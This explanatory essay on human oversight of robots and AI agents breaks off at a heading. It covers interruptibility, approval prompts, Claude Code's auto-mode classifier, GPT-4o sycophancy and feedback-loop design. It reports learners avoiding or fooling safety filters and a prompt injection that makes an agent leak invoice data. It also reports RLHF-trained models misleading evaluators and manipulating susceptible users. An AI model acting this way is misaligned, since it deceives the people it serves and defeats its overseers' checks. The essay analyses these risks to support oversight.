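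A person who interrupts a robot only to protect it from the rain can still change what the robot learns about its job. In a worse case, a robot could learn to disable its stop button because interruptions reduce its reward. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted runs from the training data is likely to introduce another bias, so it isn't a reliable solution.

They call a learner safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to behave as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether a learner has this property can depend on a small detail of how it updates its estimates. They compare two standard reinforcement learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both move the estimated value of an action towards a target:

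$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the next situation, whether or not the robot takes it. Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot takes next, even if an operator forces it.

Suppose a robot's action earns no immediate reward and leads to a situation where carrying on is worth 10 and being shut down is worth 0. An operator shuts the robot down there half the time, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. Q-learning gives the action a value of 9, as if there were no interruptions, while Sarsa gives it 4.5 on average. If the robot could instead do something worth 6 that nobody interrupts, it would choose that under Sarsa but keep to the original action under Q-learning. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible. Sarsa isn't,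 but a simple modification makes it so.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- There is a finite number of situations, and the robot can get from any of them to any other. This excludes irreversible damage.
- The robot tries every action in every situation infinitely often, and its learning rate shrinks in a suitable way.
- The stop button does not always work at first. Its reliability approaches 100% only over time, so that interruptions never prevent the robot from exploring.

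The last assumption is a problem for anyone who wants a dependable stop button. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the chance that the robot ignores the button at step $t$ can be as high as $1/\log t$, which is about 14% after 1,000 steps and still 7% after a million. Designers can reduce this chance by choosing a smaller constant, but the proof does not apply if the button is perfectly reliable from the start. The proof also covers only learners that store a separate value for each action in each situation, whereas today's robots use neural networks.

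Researchers initially thought the important difference was between off-policy methods such as Q-learning, which can learn about one policy while following another, and on-policy methods such as Sarsa, which learn about the policy they follow. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this distinction doesn't predict the result. They analysed what happens when a supervisor or a safety filter changes a learner's actions:

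| Learning method | How it treats changes to its actions |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | Ignores them |
| Sarsa, using the action the policy would have chosen next | Ignores them |
| Sarsa, using the action actually taken next | Has an incentive to avoid situations where they occur |
| Methods that only compare total reward, such as evolution strategies | Have an incentive to avoid those situations, and also to choose actions that do not trigger a change |

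The last incentive could lead a policy to look harmless to its supervisor when it isn't. Langlois and Everitt cite a 2018 experiment in which a learner found inputs that fooled the filter meant to block its dangerous actions. But a robot that learns to ignore changes to its actions has no reason to avoid damaging its own arm, even though the damage would prevent it from carrying out some of the actions it chooses.

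Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have given the robot the right reward, so an interruption contains no information about the task. This assumption holds for the warehouse robot, whose job stays the same when it rains, but not for most interventions that developers use for training. If an operator stops a robot because it is about to crush a box, and the reward doesn't count crushed boxes, a learner that ignores the interruption will repeat the mistake.

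Methods such as RLIF and EIL therefore deliberately train the policy to avoid interventions. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies a simple version, in which the expert's only feedback is an emergency stop when something bad happens. Avoiding stops is a good goal if the policy can achieve it only by behaving well. But a policy could reduce its penalties equally by making 60% fewer errors or by making errors that the operator is 60% less likely to notice. The robot experiments described here don't show a policy learning to hide its errors, but most would not detect it, because they measure task success and intervention rate.

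## Approvals and ratings given to language models and their agents

Robot operators mostly give feedback by taking the controls. People who use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies, more often click a button to approve an action the model proposes or to rate an answer with a thumbs up or down. An approval is part of the immediate loop because it permits one action now. Ratings don't change the answer already given, but developers can use them to train later models, which makes them part of the learning loop.

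Approvals matter mainly for agents, which are language models that can also act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages.

### How often people approve

For a long time Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked users by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

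A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, and neither does a high override rate for hospital alerts. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are clearly willing to disagree with it. That doesn't show that they approve commands without checking them, since there are many more reasons to dislike a plan than one step of it.

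Many users have stopped answering approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover a whole programming language, such as Python, so they allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all approval prompts turned off.

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that the researchers were evaluating them, but not on what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

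The testers had little at stake, since the code wasn't theirs. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully, much as the drivers on Volvo's test track might have steered on a real road. Low stakes explain the decline less well, because they were the same at the start of a session as at the end. (The testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.)

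Smaller studies suggest why people approve permission prompts. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Developers therefore can't treat approvals as a measure of trust, just as they can't treat takeovers as a measure of distrust.

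*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some involved both. The reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm, because they don't cover the times it caused none.

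### What the prompt shows

Some dangerous requests look harmless even to a careful reader. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" seems routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in use show only the raw command on one line.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case. A user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can tell that the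 request breaks the user's instruction.

In a test of four kinds of prompt, 80 volunteers (20 per kind) each made 12 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
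| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last row adds no new facts, only a sentence connecting the existing ones, such as a statement that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Its advantage over the log is uncertain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

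Even with the best prompt, people approved a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of the requests they saw were unsafe and they had good reason to be suspicious. Better prompts also take longer to read. A user who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about 27 minutes on them at the speed in the first row and 55 minutes at the speed in the last. People may not keep spending that much time reading when nearly every request is harmless.

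### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Users can also supervise an agent by watching it work and interrupting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the stretch between the agent starting work and stopping), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

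Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Users who approve each step have little need to interrupt, but those who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. This is plausible, because people who had stopped paying attention should interrupt less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

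The interruption rate doesn't show whether experienced users supervise well, because nobody knows how many problems they missed. In a hypothetical example, an agent goes wrong in 10% of a new user's turns, and she notices half of these problems, so she interrupts in 5% of turns. Later she gives it harder work. It goes wrong in 20% of turns and she notices 45% of the problems, so she interrupts in 9%. Her interruptions have nearly doubled, but the problems she misses have risen from 5% of turns to 11%. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks might explain part of the increase in interruptions, and that the product's default settings steer new users towards approving each step. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

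The reasons for interrupting add to the doubt. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Less often, users had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but most of the interruptions look like ordinary steering. A language model sorted the reasons because privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the sessions.

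Interrupting also comes later than approving. If an agent is halfway through a bad rewrite of some code, the user can stop it and restore the old version. If it has already deleted a database or sent an email, stopping it won't undo the action. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible, so watching and interrupting may work well for supervising most actions, but it works poorly for the few irreversible ones, where much of the serious harm can occur.

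I don't think these figures are enough to show whether operators were actively monitoring or had become complacent.

The experiment with planted commands measured what people miss at an approval prompt. A similar test of people who watch an agent and interrupt it would be much more informative than counting their interruptions.

### The argument that oversight wears down the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue her own goal and check the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them, so she falls back on shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. The user also does less of the work herself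 and, as Bainbridge warned, loses the skill she needs to check it.

Mitchell and her co-authors add that developers make the problem worse by measuring speed and task completion while leaving oversight to the user. They want developers to give the needs of the person supervising the agent as much weight as the agent's abilities.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, which relies on other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own. Their argument combines two kinds of decline, and the evidence for them is uneven. Decades of automation research support the first, loss of attention during a session, as does the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers. The evidence is much thinner for the second, loss of skill over months or years. The paper cites a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but calls it initial evidence,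 and writing an essay is quite different from supervising an agent. If a developer does lose her skills, the cause may be that she has stopped writing code, in which case she would lose them even if she supervised nothing.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while a plan is under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Their first reply shows that the task is harder, but not that people can't learn it, and the experienced users who switch from approving to interrupting may be learning it. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that people seldom read explanations closely and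 that an explanation can be wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that better prompts cut unsafe approvals by more than half, but that people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, which fits both positions.

### Replacing routine approvals with automated checks

Some companies have concluded that people should review less because they review badly. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argues that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions soon stop paying attention. Hembree (2026) writes in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon prefers automated guardrails, narrow permissions, complete records and a named person who answers for what an agent does. Hembree adds that Amazon sells services for running agents,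 and that customers can run many more agents if nobody has to approve each step.

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, which became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its paid plans in August 2026. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no approval. For riskier actions, a second language model, the classifier, decides whether the action is dangerous and whether the user asked for it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve something it should block. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

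The classifier's two stages involve the same trade-off as an alarm threshold. A quick first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic staff, and a slower second look at the flagged actions cut this to 0.4%. But in a set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the second look raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate after both stages could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

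The classifier did far better than people on the planted commands. Anthropic's totals give this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier blocked 89.0% of the commands. Requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve a command before it ran would have raised this to only 89.6%, because the testers refused 5.2% of the commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked.

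This comparison favours the classifier in one important respect. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they lacked a real user's main advantage, which is knowing what she meant by her request. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. The hotline staff in Allegheny County had a similar advantage over the automated system when they caught wrong scores. Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review where mistakes would have very serious consequences.

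Results from real use are also encouraging. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These results are hard to interpret because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work, and because a language model graded the harm.

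*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about automated approval in general. It tested agents that operate a mobile phone and answer permission pop-ups themselves. Instructing them to ask whether the task required the permission reduced unnecessary grants by the more permissive models, but it also made some models refuse permissions that the task needed.

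#### When the checker shares the agent's blind spots

An automated check is also less useful if it fails in the same places as the agent. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses this with a formula from research on software reliability. Let $b$ be the chance that an agent makes a dangerous error in a given situation, and $t$ the chance that the checker misses it. Averaged over all situations, the share of errors that get past both is

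$$P_{\text{escape}} = \text{mean}(b) \times \text{mean}(t) + \text{Cov}(b,t)$$

The covariance is positive when the situations that are hard for the agent are also hard for the checker. In a hypothetical example, both are perfect in 90% of situations, but in the other 10% the agent errs half the time and the checker misses half of the errors. The agent's error rate and the checker's miss rate each average 5% across all situations, so if the two failed independently, 0.25% of actions would be errors that the checker missed. The actual rate is 2.5%, ten times as high.

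Ghanem argues that models trained on similar data tend to share such blind spots. He says this remains a hypothesis for a whole chain of models that build, defend and test software, though experiments on pairs of models give it some support. The concern is relevant to auto mode because Anthropic described a classifier that ran on one Claude model and checked the actions of another. The classifier missed 17% of the real overreaching actions but 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. One would expect this pattern if the models shared blind spots, but the comparison isn't a fair test because the two sets contain different kinds of danger.

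A checker from a different model family, or a conventional program that tests for a specific fault, can restore some of the independence. Ghanem leaves people to decide what the system should do, answer for the results and keep the power to stop everything, but a person who clicks through a hundred prompts does none of these very well.

### How ratings shape a model

An approval, however careless, permits only one action, but a rating can influence how a model answers millions of people. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, describes the process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During reinforcement learning, each response the model writes gets a score based on several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users.

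The weight given to users' ratings can determine whether training favors honesty or flattery. In an invented example, an honest response scores 0.70 on the main signal and 0.60 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.65 and 0.80. If ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest response scores higher overall, 0.690 to 0.665. If they count for 30%, the flattering one scores higher, 0.695 to 0.670, and training will make flattery more common.

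#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this seems to have happened to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI released an update on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Because OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode,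 attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

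The trial with users was a weaker safeguard than it appeared, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training had just taught the model to attract good ratings of this kind, so it would do well on that measure.

OpenAI noticed the problem over the weekend after the release. Late on Sunday it changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, let volunteers try some models early and give more weight to expert testers' opinions. Behavioural problems can now block a release even when the metrics are good. In its first account of the problem, OpenAI also promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, which would help only with flattery that people eventually tire of.

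### Learning to satisfy the person who rates

Two experiments had shown the risk the year before. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues had people judge a model's answers that they couldn't easily check, before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The study took 150 hours of human work and compared people's verdicts with the correct answers. After training, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers as right (the false positive rate) rose by 24% on questions about long texts and by 18% on programming problems. The researchers had used ordinary training methods and hadn't set out to produce a misleading model.

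A developer who looked only at the evaluators' verdicts could mistake a more convincing model for a more accurate one. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and evaluators accept all of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Its score is 76. If the model becomes more convincing, so that evaluators accept 60% of the wrong answers, its score rises to 84, although it still answers only 60 questions correctly.

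Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied feedback from users instead of hired evaluators. They trained language models by reinforcement learning on ratings from simulated users, in settings that resembled practical uses of a chatbot. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who would reward such behavior. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

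This makes the problem hard to find with spot checks. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of theirs, and will otherwise usually include only a few. The average rating would also look good. Simulated users may be easier to exploit than real ones, so the experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour but not how common it is in products.

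Mitchell and colleagues cite more recent research in which users preferred sycophantic models to less sycophantic ones and trusted them more. They also cite a study by Sharma and colleagues of real conversations with Claude, in which users gave favourable ratings to conversations that had left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that fluent, confident and agreeable answers discourage people from checking them. If so, the qualities that earn an answer a good rating also make people less likely to notice its errors.

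Approvals can cause the same trouble if developers use them as ratings. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve quickly, the developer counts each approval as a success, and training favours confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim. Users then examine the agent's work even less. A developer who treated the testers' approvals as signs of good behaviour would have recorded 910 of the 1,053 planted dangerous commands as successes.

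Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk and don't document it in a deployed agent. They cite work in which agents concealed failures from their users, for example by fabricating files, but that work doesn't show that careless approvals taught the agents to do this. In their view, developers can use approvals for training only if they also independently measure how well people were reviewing when they gave those approvals.

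## Designing the feedback loop

Suppose a company's robots pack 10,000 boxes of fragile goods a month while operators watch over video, ready to take over the arms by remote control. At the end of each month, engineers retrain the policy on the log and release a new version. Last month the operators made 33 justified interventions, but the engineers can't tell from that number whether the robots failed 40 times or 100.

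The company is fictional, but researchers have tested some of the choices it faces in one such cycle, from the operator's shift to the release of the next version.

### Periodic return to manual control

Operators who only watch soon start missing things, so the company could have them do the job by hand from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. They used a flight simulation like the one in the 1993 complacency experiments, over three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group took over monitoring the engine from the automated routine for ten minutes. In a second group, only participants who had been catching too few failures took over. The routine stayed on for everyone else. All the groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes, but both groups with a manual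 period caught significantly more afterwards.

*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a US Navy report, gives figures for what appears to be the same experiment. The 18 participants, none of them pilots, caught about 35% of the failures at first. Two of the three groups then had a manual period. In the first ten minutes after it, those two groups caught about 60% of the failures, while the third group caught about 30%. Experienced pilots caught more failures overall and improved in the same way.

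The benefit faded over the following blocks of the experiment. In another experiment in the report, people were therefore given the task back twice, after 40 minutes and again after 70, and their detection stayed better than before the first manual period. If the packing company copied that schedule, its operators would work by hand for ten minutes in every 30 and lose a third of the automation's help. The company would presumably prefer one manual period per shift, but these experiments lasted two hours at most, so they don't show whether that would be enough.

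Switching too often can also hurt performance. In another experiment in the Navy report, people could turn on automatic tracking for two minutes at a time, and did so between three and ten times in a 20-minute session. Performance was worse in sessions with more switches, but the analysis was preliminary, and people who were struggling may have turned on automatic tracking more often. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2013) also describes regular switching as a problematic long-term strategy, because people incur a penalty each time they take over or give up manual control.

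A manual period that restores attention doesn't necessarily preserve the skills an operator needs in an emergency. A 2013 Federal Aviation Administration safety alert, quoted by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, encouraged airlines to give pilots regular manual flying, such as when workload is low and outside the airspace where aircraft fly with reduced vertical separation. But the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, had to take over at high altitude, in turbulence, after the airspeed sensors failed. Flying by hand in easy conditions would not have prepared them for that. The packing company has the same problem on a smaller scale, so its operators should practise the rare and difficult boxes as well as those that happen to come along. Their practice also gives the engineers fresh demonstrations for training.

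### Deciding before seeing the advice

The company's robots sometimes stop and propose an action, such as a different grip, for an operator to approve. An operator who sees the proposal before she has thought about the problem may simply accept it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", ways of making people think at the moment of decision. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient with the most carbohydrate for a similar-tasting one that contained little. A simulated AI, which was sometimes wrong, suggested what to swap. In one design, participants chose first and could change their answer after seeing the suggestion. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button. Buçinca and her colleagues compared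 these designs with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance, although participants still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have decided better alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The designs also helped more when people enjoyed mental effort, so they may help least with the operators who are most inclined to accept suggestions without checking them.

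These designs also take time. An operator with 100 proposals a day would spend 50 minutes waiting if each appeared after a 30-second delay. Deciding first adds the full time of a decision even when the robot is right. The company could limit the burden by using these designs only where a mistake would be expensive. It can't use them for the thousands of small movements the robot makes without approval.

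Deciding before seeing the system's proposal can also turn operators' overreliance on the system (misuse) into underreliance (disuse). In a study by Dzindolet and colleagues, students answered before they saw the detector's output, and most then preferred their own answers even when they knew the detector had performed far better. The company would therefore have to check both whether its operators were accepting fewer bad proposals and whether they had begun to reject good ones.

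If an operator names a grip before seeing the robot's proposal, the log gives the learning loop an independent judgement. Agreement between the two is then much better evidence that the robot was right than if she had approved a grip she had already seen, because her approval would partly copy the robot's choice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend recording the prior decisions of agents' users too, partly because the records can be audited later.

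### Reviewing a sample of uneventful cases

Having the operator decide first doesn't cover the boxes that a robot packs without stopping and nobody touches. For those, the company could borrow the regular review sample that Conklin and colleagues propose for their submarine security display. They also want the sample to make the automation's reliability seem variable to the operator, because people monitor automation less well when its reliability is constant, but they haven't tested whether it has that effect.

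A random sample gives the packing company only a little evidence about failures that its operators missed. Suppose the robots failed 100 times and the operators caught 33 of the failures, leaving 67 among the 9,967 boxes in which nobody intervened. A reviewer who opens 500 of those boxes will find three or four failures on average. If she finds three, her estimate for the month is about 60 missed failures, with a 95% range of about 12 to 175. At a minute per box, this takes her more than eight hours.

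The company can learn more from the same effort by sampling heavily where failures are likely, such as boxes of glassware or runs in which the robot stalled, and then correcting for the uneven sampling. It should also give the review to someone other than the operator who let the box pass, because the operator has a reason not to find the fault. Random review finds real failures, but even with these changes it is a slow way to estimate a small failure rate.

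### Planting faults to measure the operator

Airport security measures what people notice more directly. During ordinary screening, threat image projection software inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of real bags, then shows the screener whether she caught the planted item. Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose planting known errors in an AI agent's output. An employer could give an operator who misses them a break, a different task or more training. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands was a one-off test of this kind.

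Suppose the packing company mixes 100 recordings of faulty packing into its operators' normal work, and they catch 33. If they catch real failures at the same rate, then

$$\text{real failures} \approx \frac{\text{justified interventions}}{\text{detection rate}} = \frac{33}{0.33} = 100$$

They have therefore missed about 67 real failures. If they had caught 82 of the planted faults, the same 33 interventions would imply only about 40 real failures in total.

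The estimate of 100 real failures is rough. Operators caught 33 of the 100 planted faults, so their true detection rate could be from about 24% to 43%, which puts the number of real failures between about 80 and 140. That range reflects only chance in the planted sample. Chance also affected how many real failures the operators caught, and including that widens the range to roughly 70 to 150. Planting 400 faults would narrow the first range to about 90 to 115, but operators would have four times as many fake problems to deal with.

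A more serious uncertainty is whether people notice planted faults as readily as real ones. Planted faults may be easier to notice because engineers tend to choose failures they have already thought of, edited video can leave visible traces, and operators learn to recognise recordings they have seen before. If operators notice only 20% of real failures, about 165 occurred. Planted faults may also be harder to notice, because engineers picked subtle examples or because a short recording lacks cues such as an odd noise or a robot that keeps struggling. If operators notice half of real failures, only about 66 occurred.

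The random review can help here because it contains real failures. If it repeatedly turns up many more missed failures than the planted faults would suggest, the planted faults are too easy. A company with the resources for both can use planted faults for a precise estimate and the review to check that estimate for bias.

Planting faults also changes the behaviour it measures. The company's operators now encounter about 200 faults a month instead of 100, so they have more reason to watch, and may watch less when the planting stops. The added incentive is a benefit while the planting continues, but the company shouldn't assume that the measured detection rate applies to sites without planted faults.

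A planted fault could also cause an operator to miss a real one, so the software should plant faults only when a brief distraction is safe. Her response to a planted fault must never move a real robot, and the software has to label that response in the log so that engineers can exclude it from the training data and the intervention count.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could reuse to judge people's performance. They add that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim for it. If the packing company paid a bonus for every planted fault caught, its operators could earn more by flagging anything slightly odd. The company should therefore mix in recordings of faultless packing and count how often operators interrupt those.

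### What to record

Engineers need to know more about an intervention than how the arms moved before and after it. Four details matter most:

| Detail | What engineers can do with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's reason | Separate a dangerous failure from a preference | Asking takes time, and people in a hurry give false answers |
| How long after the fault began she acted | Decide which of the robot's earlier actions to exclude from training | Someone has to judge when the fault began |
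| Whether she was looking | Avoid treating unattended runs as approved | Cameras are intrusive, and people can look without noticing |
| Who she is | Allow for differences in speed and strictness, and remove her data if necessary | The log becomes personal data |

To avoid the trouble Tesla had with its compulsory prompt, the company should wait until the robot is safe before asking why the operator intervened, and perhaps ask only about a sample of interventions. The menu should also include harmless reasons, such as wanting to do the task oneself, and an option to give no reason.

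Since operators may not report their own delays honestly, a reviewer could watch the video and mark where the fault began. Methods for learning from late corrections could then use the reviewer's mark instead of a fixed cut-off. The company doesn't need to have every intervention reviewed if it can measure each operator's typical delay from a sample.

Eye tracking gives only weak evidence of attention, since some drivers on the Volvo test track hit a garbage bag they were looking at. Mitchell and colleagues suggest signals that don't require a camera. For example, someone may be paying less attention if she reviews proposals faster while approving just as many, spends no longer on complicated ones than on simple ones, or stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. But people also get faster as they get better at the job. Engineers could use these signals to choose which approvals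 to check, and could plant faults to find out whether a reviewer became less accurate as she sped up.

### Removing one person's corrections

An operator may later withdraw consent to the use of her data, or the company may discover that she taught the robots a bad habit. In *Who Taught the Robot That?* (November 2026), Pathak and Krishna examined whether engineers can undo one person's influence on a policy. They simulated a robot that carries an object through either of two gaps in a wall and a robot arm that places an object on a shelf. Three users took turns correcting each robot, and the policy trained on the corrections after every session. The users disagreed about things such as the route, the final position and the speed.

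The users were computer programs, so the researchers could rerun the whole history without one of them and use the robot's resulting policy as the target. A real company can't do this, because it can't ask its other operators to repeat weeks of work.

When users took over completely, deleting one user's data and retraining once on everything else produced a policy 1.3 times as far from the target as random variation in training would explain. This was mainly because the original policy had trained on the latest sessions last, whereas a single round of retraining mixes all the sessions together.

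The researchers got a better result by replaying the updates. They started from the copy of the policy saved just before the user's first session, then repeated all the later sessions in their original order without that user. With complete takeovers, this came as close to the target as random variation allowed. Replaying required a log of the session order and each update's random seed and number of training steps.

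Replay did not fully work when users only nudged the robot. A nudge produces a mixture of two actions,

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a^{\text{robot}} + \alpha\,a^{\text{exp}}$$

where $a^{\text{robot}}$ is what the robot would have done, $a^{\text{exp}}$ is what the user wants, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the nudge. Suppose an operator who is now leaving taught a robot to steer 10° left at a point where it would otherwise go straight. Her colleague wants it to steer 10° right and nudges it with a strength of 0.3. The recorded correction is 0.7 × 10° left plus 0.3 × 10° right, or 4° left. Without the first operator it would have been 3° right. Deleting her data leaves her colleague's correction pointing in the direction that she taught.

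None of the tested methods recovered the target policy when the feedback came as moderate nudges. Recalculating each correction from what the user really wanted still left the policy's actions about as far from the target, because the removed user had also changed which situations the other users encountered. This is a drawback of shared control, and it gives a company that may have to remove people's data a reason to prefer full takeovers.

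The company could also stop accepting the person's feedback and let the remaining operators retrain the robot. In one test, the robot at first used a harmful user's preferred gap 66 percentage points more often than the target policy did. After eight more rounds with other users, who all preferred the other gap, the difference was still 10 points, because training kept reusing the old corrections. When the researchers deleted those corrections from the stored data, the difference fell to one point. This method takes much less work than replay and may be enough to correct unwanted behaviour, though not to keep a promise to remove someone's influence completely.

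Engineers should be cautious about using a feedback log to blame someone. When one of three users was clearly harmful, replaying the log identified that user in 85–95% of runs. With six users whose preferences were random, replay ranked their influence no better than a count of each user's corrections did, and neither ranking was good.

Pathak and Krishna acknowledge that their users were perfectly consistent, that the policies were small networks, and that the effects were small compared with the random variation in training. Nobody knows yet whether replay works as well for the large models that control newer robots, and repeating months of their training would be expensive.

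The log is also a privacy risk. The researchers point out that it still contains the removed person's data, as does every copy of the policy saved after her first session, so the company has to delete both once the replay is finished. Those copies include the versions the company would return to if an update went wrong. It would have to replace them with replayed versions, and test those first, because no robot has ever run them.

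### Releasing an update

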